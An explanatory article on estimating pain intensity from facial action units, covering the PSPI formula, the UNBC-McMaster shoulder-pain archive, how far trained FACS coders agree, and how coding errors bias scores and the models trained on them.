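# Reliability and validity of automated pain-intensity estimates from facial action units

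## How facial movements are turned into a pain score

Automated pain assessment uses software to estimate how much pain a person is in without asking them. Most systems analyze video of the face for a few small movements, such as a lowered brow or a tightened eyelid, and score how strong the pain appears to be. Psychologists and computer scientists have built such systems since the 2000s, mostly as research prototypes, and at least one company sells a smartphone app with a facial component. Most of this software was developed using faces that trained people had graded by eye.

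Pain is an experience that no instrument can measure directly, so clinicians ask patients to rate it. This rating, known as self-report, is the usual standard. Clinicians often collect it with a visual analogue scale (VAS), where the patient marks a point on a line running from no pain to the worst pain.

### Patients who cannot give a rating

Many patients cannot report their own pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain's fact sheet *Pain Assessment in the Most Vulnerable Children* lists newborns and toddlers, children with neurological or communication impairments, and children under sedation. Pain affects more than 59% of critically ill children, according to *Pain Pathophysiology and Assessment in Pediatric Critical Care* (Leong, Alladin-Karan and colleagues, 2026). Up to 70% of adults in intensive care, many of them sedated or on a ventilator, cannot report their own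 pain, according to the review *Metric Anatomy of Pain*. People with dementia or another cognitive impairment are another large group. More than half of them have pain every day, according to *Limited Australian clinical guidelines for pain assessment in hospitalized older adults*, and staff often overlook it.

Nurses already assess the faces of patients on ventilators using the Behavioral Pain Scale, a checklist with one item each for facial expression, arm movements and how well the patient tolerates the machine. But such checklists have insufficient reliability and validity, according to *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, and they take staff time. *Painful Data* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2011) describes intensive-care nurses checking for pain about every four hours, which leaves long gaps that a camera could fill. The American Society for Pain Management Nursing's *ASPMN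 2024 Position Statement* (Herr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) states that no valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists, so nurses must infer pain from several kinds of evidence. A facial score would be one more piece of that evidence, and whether it deserves a larger role depends on how people make the score.

### Grading movements by eye

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, is a manual for describing any facial movement as a set of numbered action units (AUs). Each AU is a visible movement made by one facial muscle or muscle group. For instance, AU4 lowers the brow, and AU12 pulls the corners of the lips up, as in a smile. FACS distinguishes 44 AUs without assigning them meanings, so coders record which movements occurred without judging whether they were related to pain.

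The coder also grades the intensity of most action units with a letter from A to E. A is a trace, B just meets the manual's minimum requirements, and E is the strongest possible movement. Researchers then convert the letters to the numbers 1 to 5 and score an absent movement as 0.

This is where judgment enters. No ruler records how far the eyebrow traveled. The coder looks at the face, decides whether anything moved at all, and then decides whether the movement was a trace, slight or strong. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, call FACS only "relatively" objective and give the rating of intensity as their example of why. (Kenneth Prkachin helped to devise the pain score that most of this software uses, so this is not an outsider's complaint.)

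Coding is also slow. Learning the system takes about 100 hours of study. A coder then has to replay each clip in slow motion and stop it repeatedly. Prkachin and Hammal estimate that this takes around 100 minutes for each minute of video, or about 17 minutes for a ten-second clip. *Automated Pain Detection from Facial Expressions using FACS* (2018) gives the same ratio and concludes that full coding is unlikely to be useful in a busy clinic. Researchers turned to automation more to avoid this work than because they believed a machine would detect facial movements better.

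### The PSPI formula

Prkachin had found in 1992 that four facial actions carried most of the information about pain. Prkachin and Solomon (2008), in *The structure, reliability and validity of pain expression*, returned to the question with 129 people who had shoulder pain. Several movements separated painful from non-painful tests, but the same four actions seemed to go together as a single expression. The index that the two researchers built on them is the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity (PSPI), which gives a score to one frame of video:

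PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Each term stands for one of the four actions:

- AU4 is brow lowering, worth 0 to 5 points.
- AU6 is cheek raising and AU7 is eyelid tightening. Both narrow the eyes, and only the stronger one counts, for 0 to 5 points.
- AU9 is nose wrinkling and AU10 is upper-lip raising. Again only the stronger one counts, for 0 to 5 points.
- AU43 is eye closure, worth 1 point if the eyes are shut and 0 if they are open.

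The highest possible score is therefore 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16. Only the higher score in each pair is used, so that a single squint or sneer isn't counted twice. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* omits this step for AU9 and AU10 and adds them together, which would raise the highest possible score to 21.

Eye closure adds at most one point to the score, however tightly the person shuts their eyes. A frame with closed eyes and nothing else scores 1, the same as a frame with only a trace of brow lowering. The sum also treats the letter grades as evenly spaced, so going from a trace to a slight movement adds as much as going from a very strong movement to the strongest possible one. But FACS grades are ordinal, meaning they rank movements by intensity without guaranteeing equal steps between grades.

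The choice of movements is also debatable. Prkachin and Hammal describe a systematic review of 37 studies in which mouth opening (AU25, AU26 or AU27) reliably distinguished pain from no pain, as did the brow, eye and nose movements. PSPI includes no mouth movement except the raised upper lip. In the same review, eye closure was a consistent sign of clinical pain but not of experimentally induced pain.

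Careful coders try to keep their expectations from affecting the grades. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, a case study of a patient with brain damage, Prkachin coded video of immersions in painfully cold and in warm water. He watched the clips in random order with the sound off, so that he did not know which condition he was seeing, and scored a frame every 67 milliseconds. Blinding protects against bias, but a coder can still be unsure whether to grade a movement B or C.

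### The UNBC-McMaster archive

Much of the evidence on automated PSPI scores comes from one collection of videos, the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive, which grew out of the 2008 shoulder study. Researchers at McMaster University and the University of Northern British Columbia recruited 129 people, 63 men and 66 women, through physiotherapy clinics and advertisements on the McMaster campus. Their diagnoses included arthritis, bursitis and dislocation, and over half were taking medication for their pain.

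Each person did a series of standard arm movements, lifting the arm in two directions and rotating it inward and outward. In the active tests, the patient stood and moved the arm as far as possible. In the passive tests, the patient lay on a bed while a physiotherapist moved the arm to its limit or until the patient asked her to stop. The tests covered both arms so that the healthy side served as a comparison. After a 20-minute break, everyone repeated the series.

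The archive holds three kinds of pain measure, and it is important to keep them apart.

Right after each test, the patient used a 10 cm visual analogue scale (VAS) to rate the worst pain the test had caused. The patient also picked words from two 15-step lists, one for the intensity of the sensation ("extremely weak" to "extremely intense") and one for its unpleasantness ("bearable" to "excruciating").

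An observer rating is a person's overall judgment of how much pain someone on video seems to be in, made without coding action units. Observers with considerable training in recognizing pain watched each recording and rated the pain from 0 (no pain) to 5 (strong pain).

The third measure is PSPI. One of three certified FACS coders graded 11 action units in each frame of every test, marking eye closure only as present or absent. Earlier work had linked these action units to pain. A fourth coder reviewed all the coding, and Lucey and colleagues report 95% agreement on a sample of frames that coders scored independently.

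Each video has one self-report for each scale and one observer rating, but a PSPI score for every frame. To compare them, researchers must reduce hundreds of frame scores to a single figure, such as the peak or the average, and that choice can change the result.

In 2011 the team released part of the collection to other researchers, consisting of 200 videos of 25 people with 48,398 coded frames. Researchers still have to request it through the University of Pittsburgh and sign an agreement that forbids commercial use. Prkachin and Hammal cite a 2019 review in which about 41% of the published work on automatic pain assessment from the face used this small release.

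All the videos in the release come from the active tests, which matters for any model trained on it. When Kunz, Prkachin and colleagues (2021), in *Faces of clinical pain*, went back to the full archive and coded all 44 action units, they chose the passive tests of the painful arm because those bring out more facial expression. Even there, they found a "stoic" group of patients who showed no discernible facial action. The faces in the release are also nearly all turned toward the camera, with over 99% of frames within 20 degrees of frontal. A patient lying on a pillow in a hospital ward will not face the camera so consistently.

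Most of the frames show none of the facial movements included in PSPI. In Lucey and colleagues' table of scores, 40,029 frames score 0, which is 82.7% of the total (83.6% in their text), so a program that always output 0 would be correct on more than four frames in five. Another 7,474 frames score between 1 and 4. Only 895 frames, fewer than 2%, score 5 or more, and just five score 15 or 16.

The letter grades are also mostly low. About 65% of the release's codes for the five graded action units in the formula are A or B. Most of the information in these PSPI scores therefore comes from a coder's decisions about faint movements, where it is hardest to be sure that anything happened.

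A facial score of 0 also doesn't prove that the patient felt no pain. Patients reported no pain in 35 of the 200 videos, but the trained observer saw none in 92, so the observer missed pain that the patient reported in at least 57 videos.

### Four frames worked through

For each of four example videos from the archive, Lucey and colleagues print the codes of the frame with the highest PSPI, along with the patient's and the observer's ratings. The sums below apply the formula to those codes.

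| Video | Codes at the peak frame | AU4 + eyes + nose/lip + closure | PSPI | Self-report (VAS, 0–10) | Observer rating (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6C, 9B, 43 | 0 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| b | 4A, 6D, 7D, 12D, 43 | 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| c | 4E, 6A, 7E, 9D, 10D, 25C, 43 | 5 + 5 + 4 + 1 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| d | 4B, 6C, 12C, 43 | 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

In video b, the cheek and the eyelid both have grade D, but the pair adds 4 points to the score instead of 8. The strong pull at the lip corners (12D) adds nothing, and neither do the parted lips (25C) in video c.

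The caption gives video c a PSPI of 14, but its codes add up to 15. The total would be 14 if the closed eyes were left out or if the brow were graded D instead of E. The printed paper doesn't show whether the error is in a code or in the total. A one-point error on one frame is trivial, but it shows how easily small clerical errors get into a score that people assemble by hand.

Videos a, b and d all have a peak PSPI of 6, but the patient in video a reported pain of 9 out of 10, while the patients in b and d reported 6. The observers rated the same three videos 5, 4 and 2, respectively. Video c shows by far the strongest grimace of the four, yet the patient reported 7, less than the patient in video a, and the observer rated it 3. These examples are enough to show that a PSPI of 6 does not correspond to a fixed amount of felt pain. However, four hand-picked videos cannot show how well PSPI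 tracks pain in general, and a peak score does not reflect how long the expression lasted.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

A developer's claim that a system measures pain "accurately" could mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Agreement between trained coders is a matter of reliability, the degree to which a measurement repeats when the coder, the occasion or the frame changes. A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. At an ICC of 0.80, four-fifths of the variation reflects differences between, say, the videos, and the rest is noise from the raters or from chance. Prkachin and Hammal mention 0.80 as a typical target for observer ratings, and researchers can reach it by averaging over more raters. Averaging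 over FACS coders is also possible in principle, but each minute of video takes 100 minutes to code, so few teams can do it.

To test whether the software matches the coders, researchers use the coder's score as the label, which is the value the model learns to reproduce and is then tested against. A good result shows only that the program can stand in for a coder on faces like the ones in the test. Software that reproduced every code in the table above would give videos a, b and d a score of 6 each, and it would be exactly as informative about those patients' pain as the human coder was.

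Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of pain for a stated use. The use matters because a score might be good enough to show that one patient's pain is easing after a drug, yet useless for deciding which of two patients is in more pain. Testing validity requires a criterion, an independent measure of pain to compare with the score. The usual criterion is self-report. Another is a stimulus that experimenters know to be painful, such as heat at a set temperature.

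The observer ratings in the archive illustrate the difference between reliability and validity. As evidence of reliability, a second observer rated 210 of the trials, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.80. Observer ratings also correlated at 0.74 with the patients' VAS scores, which is evidence of their validity. Neither figure measures the reliability or validity of PSPI. Prkachin and Solomon reported that PSPI agreed with self-report, but how closely it agrees is the subject of separate studies.

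Self-report is an imperfect criterion, Prkachin and Hammal explain, because people interpret the scales differently and the social setting can push their ratings up or down. In one study they describe, participants who marked the very top of a VAS during a cold-water test often chose words implying considerably less pain when they rated their maximum pain afterward on a questionnaire. A mismatch between the facial score and the self-report therefore doesn't always mean the facial score is wrong. The people who most need a nonverbal measure also can't provide a self-report to check it against, so researchers mostly validate the score on adults who can speak, such as the shoulder patients, and then have to argue that it also works for people who can't.

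### Software that codes the face first, and software that does not

Programs can compute a pain score indirectly, by first detecting action units, or directly from facial features. *Automatically detecting pain using facial actions* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2009) compared both methods on video of patients with shoulder injuries. The indirect method used a set of detectors, each for a particular action unit, and combined their outputs into a judgment about pain. It did better than the direct method in this early comparison.

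The baseline system that Lucey and colleagues published with the archive tracks 66 points on the face, corrects for the position and size of the head, and passes the resulting shape and image to a classifier, which learns to separate positive from negative examples. To build a detector for AU4, the team used as positive examples all frames in which a coder had marked AU4, at any grade from A to E. To build a direct pain detector, they used all frames with a PSPI of 1 or more. Both choices discard information about intensity. The AU4 detector doesn't produce the letter grade required by the PSPI formula, and the pain detector was trained to classify a frame showing only closed eyes as pain, just like a frame scoring 15.

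Later systems try to estimate pain intensity, either directly or by first finding action units. In *Continuous pain intensity estimation from facial expressions*, Kaltwang, Rudovic and Pantic (2012) trained a program on the archive to output a continuous score directly. Neural networks have since become the usual tool for this, and the survey by Naseer, Tayyib and Rashid (2026), *Towards Intelligent Pain Monitoring Systems*, describes many that researchers trained or tested on the same archive. Researchers also still use action units. *Classification of elderly pain severity from automated video clip facial action unit*, a study from Thailand, used the open-source program OpenFace to find older patients' action units and then sorted the patients by pain severity.

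If a system detects action units before estimating pain, a clinician or auditor can trace a wrong score to a specific mistake, such as detecting a wrinkled nose where there was none. A system that estimates pain directly from images gives only the final score, and an error in it could come from the brow, the lighting or the shape of the patient's face.

A system that estimates pain directly, without first detecting action units, still depends on human coders if its target is PSPI, because every PSPI label is calculated from a coder's letter grades. Developers can train on self-report instead, and Prkachin and Hammal knew of four studies that had tried this with the archive by 2021. A system that detects action units first still needs coded faces to learn to recognize them, so only a direct system trained on self-report can do without coders entirely.

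## How far trained coders agree on intensity

Lucey and colleagues checked the coding in the UNBC-McMaster archive by comparing independent codings of 1,738 frames. They drew the frames at random from two tests of each of 20 people, one on the painful arm and one on the healthy arm. Agreement on which movements occurred was 95%, which they say compares favorably with other FACS research. This figure does not measure agreement on how strong the coders judged the movements to be, which also affects PSPI.

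### What the 95% counts

The figure comes from a formula by Ekman and Friesen:

index = 2 × (action units that both coders scored) ÷ (action units scored by coder 1 + action units scored by coder 2)

Suppose one coder scores a frame as 4B + 7C + 43 and another scores it as 4D + 7E + 43. Both list the same three action units, so the index is 2 × 3 ÷ 6 = 1.00, or perfect agreement. But the first coder's PSPI is 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 6 and the second's is 4 + 5 + 0 + 1 = 10. A four-point gap is large in an archive where fewer than 2% of frames score 5 or more.

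The index can also understate agreement on PSPI. If one coder attributes narrowed eyes to a raised cheek (6C) and the other to a tightened eyelid (7C), they share no action unit and the index is 0. Both codings still give a PSPI of 3, because the formula counts only the stronger of AU6 and AU7.

Lucey and colleagues do not report an ICC for the A-to-E grades, so the archive has no published figure for how consistently coders graded the intensity of actions such as a lowered brow. It does have one for how consistently observers rated overall pain, a correlation of 0.80.

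They also don't explain how they counted frames in which neither coder saw any movement. For such a frame the formula gives zero divided by zero. If the team pooled the action units from all frames before dividing, the empty frames dropped out, and 95% is a strong result for presence. If they instead calculated the index frame by frame and counted a shared blank as full agreement, the result is much weaker. About 83% of the frames in the public release have a PSPI of 0. With that share of blanks in the sample, and full agreement on all of them, an average index of only 0.71 on the remaining frames would be enough to reach 95% overall. (This is a rough illustration, since some frames with a PSPI of 0 do contain a mouth movement.)

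The 1,738 frames also provide less information than 1,738 independent frames would, because they all came from 40 short tests and neighboring frames of a video are nearly identical. The fourth coder, who reviewed the whole archive, probably caught some mistakes but could see the original grades, so the review was not an independent measurement.

Other researchers also use the Ekman-Friesen index in studies that depend on intensity. In *Pain Processing in Older Adults and Its Association with Prefrontal Characteristics* (Bunk, Emch and colleagues, 2020), the team pressed on the shoulders of 46 healthy older people and coded their faces. A second coder recoded 10% of the video segments, and the index was 0.80. The team then multiplied how often each action unit occurred by its intensity grade, so the final score included grades whose reliability the index had not measured. In *Smiling doctor,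 satisfied patient* (2025), a coder graded the intensity of medical students' facial movements, and the reliability check was the same index, at 90.5%. Coding time is probably one reason such checks stay small, as a single seven-minute consultation took about 20 hours to code.

The index is also the standard for certifying coders. The pass mark is 0.70, according to *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*. Two people who each mark ten movements and have seven in common would score 0.70. The two certified coders in that study reached 0.83 on 50 still images. Certified coders do worse on harder material. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, three certified coders coded 604 posed photographs taken from various angles. The median agreement between pairs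 of coders was 0.71, and a quarter of the photographs fell below 0.54.

### Kappa, correlations and the ICC

The same codes can produce very different agreement figures, depending on the statistic. Suppose two coders check 100 frames for one action unit. If each marks it in 10 frames, and 7 of those frames are the same, they agree on 94 frames, 7 with the movement and 87 without. Their raw agreement is 94%, but their Ekman-Friesen index is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70.

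Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each marked 10 frames at random would agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly because both would leave most frames blank. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. The Matthews correlation, which correlates the two coders' yes-or-no decisions, is also 0.67 here.

For PSPI, the more useful statistics are those that take the grades into account.

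| Statistic | Uses the intensity grades? | Allows for chance? | Falls if one coder always grades higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekman-Friesen index | No | No | No |
| Kappa on presence | No | Yes | No |
| Matthews correlation on presence | No | Yes | No |
| Pearson correlation on grades | Yes | Yes | No |
| ICC on grades | Yes | Yes | Only in the "absolute agreement" version |

Researchers can also calculate kappa on the letter grades, but basic kappa weights a disagreement between B and C as heavily as one between A and E. The ICC penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, which suits a score made by adding grades.

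The ICC also has a drawback, because its value depends on how much the faces vary in intensity. If two coders with an ICC of 0.85 score a new set of faces with half the standard deviation in real intensity, and their errors stay the same size, their ICC drops to about 0.59. An ICC measured on expressive volunteers therefore doesn't carry over to patients whose faces barely move.

### Agreement on the grades

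The clearest figures for intensity come from BP4D, a set of videos of 41 adults aged 18 to 29 recorded at Binghamton University. A professional actor led them through eight tasks meant to bring out reactions such as amusement, fear, disgust and physical pain. *FERA 2017* (Valstar, Sánchez-Lozano and colleagues, 2017) reports that two certified coders independently graded about 6% of the data. Their ICC averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 across action units.

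That is good agreement, with about 15% of the variation in grades due to noise. But the coders graded intensity for only seven action units, of which three (AU4, AU6 and AU10) are in the PSPI formula. They did not grade eyelid tightening or nose wrinkling, which are also in the formula. The team also coded only the most expressive 20 seconds of each task, which tends to raise an ICC.

Smaller studies outside pain research have found similar values. In *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, two coders graded 35 expressions and reached an ICC of 0.83 for cheek raising and 0.86 for the lip-corner pull of a smile. *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* reports an average kappa of 0.74 for presence and an average ICC of 0.84 for intensity, based on two of the eight participants. These averages are somewhat inflated because they include AU14,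 which dimples the cheek. The coders could not reach acceptable agreement on it, so they settled its codes by discussion before the averages were calculated.

Sayette, Cohn and colleagues (2001) tested the reliability of FACS more broadly in *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System*. Two certified coders independently scored spontaneous expressions from three laboratory experiments, which used smells, social stress and cues that trigger nicotine craving, but not pain. The team rated the coders' reliability "good to excellent" for which action units occurred, how strong they were and when they happened.

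Agreement was lower in a study of adults with cerebral palsy. *Automated facial recognition system using deep learning for pain assessment in adults* (2024) reports an ICC of 0.751 for two physiotherapists who assessed 127 videos with FACS. The paper calls this excellent, but it is below the 0.80 that Prkachin and Hammal give as a typical target for observer ratings. The physiotherapists also used two other pain scales, and their ICCs for these were lower, at 0.639 for the Wong-Baker scale, on which the rater picks one of a row of drawn faces, and 0.551 for a pain checklist for adults who cannot communicate.

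Averaged over the three scales, the same two coders were fairly reliable when the pain came from muscle stretching (ICC 0.825) but mediocre when it came from an injection into a muscle (ICC 0.522). A single overall ICC would not show this difference. One possible explanation is that the reaction to a needle is brief and easy to miss.

*Pain Expressions in Dementia* (Browne, Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing PSPI itself. It involved 102 people over 65, nearly half of them in long-term care with dementia. Cameras filmed them from the front and the side as they lay still on a bed and then as a physiotherapist moved their limbs. Coders scored every frame using the same method as PSPI.

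To check reliability, two coders independently scored recordings of 21 people using all the views, and another 15 recordings using the profile view alone. With all the views, their scores correlated at 0.99 while the person lay still and 0.94 during the examination. In profile, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.92. The side view therefore cost little, which is encouraging for hospital patients who seldom face a camera. (Agreement on PACSLAC-II, a 31-item checklist of pain behaviors, suffered more. During the examination, kappa was 0.86 with all the views and 0.66 in profile.)

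These correlations are very high, but Pearson correlations don't measure whether coders gave the same scores. If one coder scored every frame two points above another, their correlation would still be 1.00. That difference would matter for software meant to raise an alarm above a fixed score. The correlations were also slightly lower during the examination, when there was more pain to grade.

### Hard grades and hard movements

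A comparison of BP4D with its follow-up, BP4D+, bears on agreement at the bottom of the scale, where most of the archive's grades lie. In BP4D, coders counted a movement as present from grade A, a trace. Two coders independently checked about 11% of the data, and the Matthews correlation between them averaged 0.91. In BP4D+, coders counted a movement only from grade B. Agreement on presence was lower for every action unit except AU15, averaging 0.79 (range 0.69 to 0.91) on about 15% of the data.

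The drop in agreement seems odd, because leaving out the faintest movements should make coding easier. Valstar and colleagues attribute it partly to the new threshold and partly to two additional coders, but the participants were also different, so the effects of these changes can't be separated. The threshold may matter because coders applying it at B must judge whether the face moved enough, not just whether it moved, as they would at A. A disagreement about intensity can then become a disagreement about presence.

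Traces are hard to code. In *RAF-AU Database* (2020), two experienced coders worked on photographs from the internet, with no neutral picture of each person for comparison. Most of their disagreements were over whether a trace was a real movement or just how the face looked at rest. Someone with a naturally heavy brow, for example, can seem to show a faint AU4 all the time. Video helps because the coder can see the face before the movement starts, but it helps less when a patient is in constant pain and never relaxes.

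Of the five graded action units in PSPI, eyelid tightening (AU7) seems the most vulnerable to this problem. In the public release of the UNBC-McMaster archive, 40% of AU7 codes are traces, compared with about a third for AU6 and AU10 and about a fifth for AU4 and AU9. AU7 is also one of the action units for which BP4D has no intensity ICC.

A broad smile complicates the coding of cheek raising (AU6) because it also pushes the cheeks up, so the coder must decide whether the muscle around the eye is also at work. *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing* notes that the updated FACS manual sets stricter criteria for AU6 when a smile is present. The smile movement (AU12) is the most frequent code in the public release, so the archive's coders probably faced this decision often.

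The worst agreement in these studies is around the mouth, on movements that PSPI leaves out. In *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets*, the frame-by-frame kappa averaged 0.66 but was between 0.21 and 0.40 for lip stretching (AU20). In the original BP4D videos, lip tightening (AU23) had the lowest agreement on presence, though it was still good at 0.81. This supports PSPI's short list of movements, but it doesn't show that coders grade those movements equally well. Valstar and colleagues give the range of ICCs in BP4D without identifying which action unit was at 0.79.

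### Are the grades objective?

Browne and colleagues call FACS an objective measure, and Sayette and colleagues say it describes facial activity objectively. There is a good case for this, since the manual defines each action unit by the visible effect of particular muscles and coders must pass an examination. Teams that check agreement on intensity with an ICC usually get values in the 0.80s. Individual untrained raters giving a quick impression would be unlikely to agree that closely.

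Coding a movement's intensity takes more inference than coding its presence. To choose between intensity grades B and C, a coder has to estimate how far the movement has gone from the resting face toward the strongest movement that face can make. The video may show neither end point, in which case the coder makes a skilled inference from experience with other faces.

Coders who agree closely can still be wrong, because people with the same training can make the same mistake. For example, two coders might both mistake the permanent creases in an 85-year-old's forehead for a trace of brow lowering. An ICC of 0.85 means that different coders give similar grades, but researchers need a physical measurement to find out whether those grades match the actual movement.

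### Perceived intensity and physical displacement

In *Capturing Dynamics*, Wang, Bruckert and colleagues (2026) collected intensity ratings for facial expressions whose strength they controlled. They fitted a digital face model to 3D recordings of real facial movements, then scaled the movements to between a tenth and five times their original size. They removed unnatural results, leaving 2,869 sequences. Viewers recruited online rated the whole expression on a five-point scale modeled on FACS grades, from "trace" to "maximum." At least 32 people rated each sequence, and the study collected 91,584 ratings in total.

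The ICC was between 0.96 and 0.98 in each session, well above anything reported for certified coders in BP4D, probably because the ratings were averaged. If those figures describe the mean of 32 ratings, which the team used as the label, one viewer's reliability is only about 0.4 to 0.6. Averaging over dozens of viewers is practical when a session of 200 clips takes 15 minutes.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how far each point on the face moved between the start of the expression and its peak, and used these distances to check by eye that the scaled-up expressions were stronger. With 3D recordings of patients, the same calculation could show whether a movement that coders grade D is larger than one they grade B. Electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin, is another possible check, although the electrodes hide part of the face from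 the coder.

Distances would not convert automatically into letter grades, because faces differ in size and in how far they can move. Measuring distances also requires a neutral face as a baseline. When the team trained software to predict the viewers' ratings, the models that used video or 3D coordinates failed to learn until the team subtracted the neutral face at the start of each sequence. The RAF-AU coders had the same difficulty with photographs, and it would recur with any patient whose face is already tense when recording begins.

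## How coder error passes into the score and the model

When a coder grades a lowered brow C and the movement was really a B, the mistake may be a one-off slip or a habit. A simple measurement model separates the two:

recorded intensity = true intensity + the coder's habitual bias + random error

True intensity is the grade a coder would give by applying the FACS manual perfectly. Bias is how far a coder's grades are above or below true intensity on average. Random error is the rest of each grade's difference from true intensity, and it averages zero over many similar movements. If a coder grades four movements of true intensity 2 as 3, 3, 2 and 4, the bias is +1 and the random errors are 0, 0, −1 and +1.

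A second coder can expose one coder's bias, such as a tendency to grade intensity too high, but not a bias they share, as when coders with the same training all read a forehead crease as a trace of AU4.

A single number for a coder's bias is also a simplification. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied three collections of emotion labels in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* and found that annotators differ in how broadly they apply a label. Where annotators had also rated intensity, the team could separate disagreement over whether an emotion was present from disagreement over how strong it was. Similarly, a FACS coder might need a lot of evidence before marking a tightened eyelid, but grade its intensity normally once it is marked.

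### From grades to PSPI

A coder who grades every visible movement one step too high adds one point to the score for each graded term in the formula that is above zero. A frame that is truly 4B + 7B + 10B should score 6, but this coder gives it 9. A frame with only a lowered brow (4B) goes from 2 to 3. The habit therefore widens the range of scores, because it adds more to expressive faces than to less expressive ones.

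If a coder is right half the time, one grade too high a quarter of the time and one grade too low a quarter of the time, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.71 of a grade. In a plain sum of three such grades with independent errors, the standard deviation would be 1.2 points. That is large for the UNBC-McMaster archive, where most of the scores above 0 are between 1 and 4.

PSPI is not a plain sum, though, because it keeps only the larger grade from each pair. Let the true grades of AU6 and AU7 both be 2, and let the same coder grade them independently. The larger recorded grade is 1 only if both are 1, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. It is 3 unless both grades are 2 or lower, so the probability of a 3 is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. That leaves 8/16 for a 2, and the expected maximum is

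(1 × 1 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 7) ÷ 16 = 2.375

Neither grade is biased, but the term is 0.375 too high on average because the formula keeps the higher of the two recorded grades. If the true grade is 2 for the brow and for both action units in each pair, the correct PSPI is 6, but the recorded PSPI averages 6.75.

The inflation is largest when the two movements are equally strong. It falls to about 0.06 with true grades of 3 and 2, and disappears with 4 and 2. It also depends on how the two errors are related. A coder who misjudges both movements by the same amount in the same direction causes no inflation. But a coder who attributes some of the cheek's movement to the eyelid raises one grade while lowering the other, and the expected maximum rises to 2.5. This mistake seems likely for AU6 and AU7, since both narrow the eyes.

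Researchers take another maximum when they summarize a video by its highest frame score. If a movement stays at grade 2 for ten frames and each frame independently has a 25% chance of being coded as 3, the chance that at least one frame gets a 3 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Coders rarely judge each frame of a held expression independently, so the real inflation is smaller.

### Frames with no movement

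When an action unit's true intensity is 0, a coder can only err by recording a higher value. Coding errors on a frame with no pain-related facial action can therefore only raise its PSPI, so even random errors bias the score upward.

Even a low error rate matters, because blank frames are so common in the archive. If coders had wrongly seen a movement in just 2% of about 40,000 truly blank frames, they would have produced about 800 false scores, or roughly 11% of all the frames in the 1-to-4 range. (This ignores mistakes in the other direction.)

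Coders also miss real traces of movement, which lowers the score, but these misses fall on different frames from those where coders mark a trace that isn't there. Both errors make the scores of blank and faintly expressive frames more alike, so a PSPI of 1 is weak evidence that the face moved.

### Errors shared by neighboring frames

A long video seems to offer protection, since averaging hundreds of frame scores should cancel random error. It does so only if the errors are independent. If each frame's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two frames' errors correlate at ρ, the average of n frames has an error variance of

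σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

Videos in the release average about 242 frames. If coder error in each frame has a standard deviation σ of 1 point and errors are independent across frames, the error in a video's average score has a standard deviation of 0.06 points. If the correlation ρ between frame errors is 0.5, that rises to 0.71 points, and a video ten times as long would barely reduce it.

Neighboring frames share errors because coders carry their decisions from one frame to the next. A coder who misjudges where a patient's brow normally rests will make the same mistake in every frame of the clip. Coding more frames of that clip can't correct the error, but having a different coder score it might.

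### What a model learns from the labels

Most programs that estimate a continuous score learn by minimizing squared error, the square of the gap between the prediction and the label. If four nearly identical faces have the labels 1, 2, 2 and 3, a prediction of 2 gives a total squared error of 2, and a prediction of 3 gives 6. The best prediction is always the average label for faces that look the same to the model:

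best prediction = average true intensity + average bias + average random error

With enough independent examples, the last term shrinks toward zero, but the bias remains. If the coder grades one step high, the labels become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the model learns to predict 3. Adding more of that coder's labels makes the model more consistent, but its predictions are still one step too high.

In pain research, it is hard to collect enough labeled data for coder errors to average out. The archive's public release covers only 25 people, and a single coder graded each frame. Large neural networks can also memorize individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. *Weakly Supervised Learning for Facial Affective Behavior Analysis* (Praveen, Cardinal and Granger, 2021) describes deep learning models as highly sensitive to label noise.

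A model that minimizes absolute error instead of squared error learns the median label. Occasional false traces on blank frames then have no effect, but the model also learns to output 0 for any faint movement that coders miss more than half the time.

Because taking the maximum of codes that contain errors inflates PSPI, developers have a reason to train models on individual action units rather than directly on PSPI. A model trained on PSPI will learn 6.75 for the face in the earlier example, because that is its average label. A model that learns each action unit separately will learn 2 for each, and applying the formula to those values gives the correct 6. The advantage is smaller in practice because the model's own estimates contain errors, and taking the maximum of those estimates also inflates the score.

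### How random error weakens a correlation

Random error also affects studies that compare facial scores with pain ratings. Write the facial score as X = T + E and the pain rating as Y = U + F, where T and U are true values and E and F are random errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, the covariance of X and Y equals the covariance of T and U. The errors do increase the variances. Reliability is the true share of the variance, so

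standard deviation of X = standard deviation of T ÷ √(reliability of X)

and likewise for Y. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

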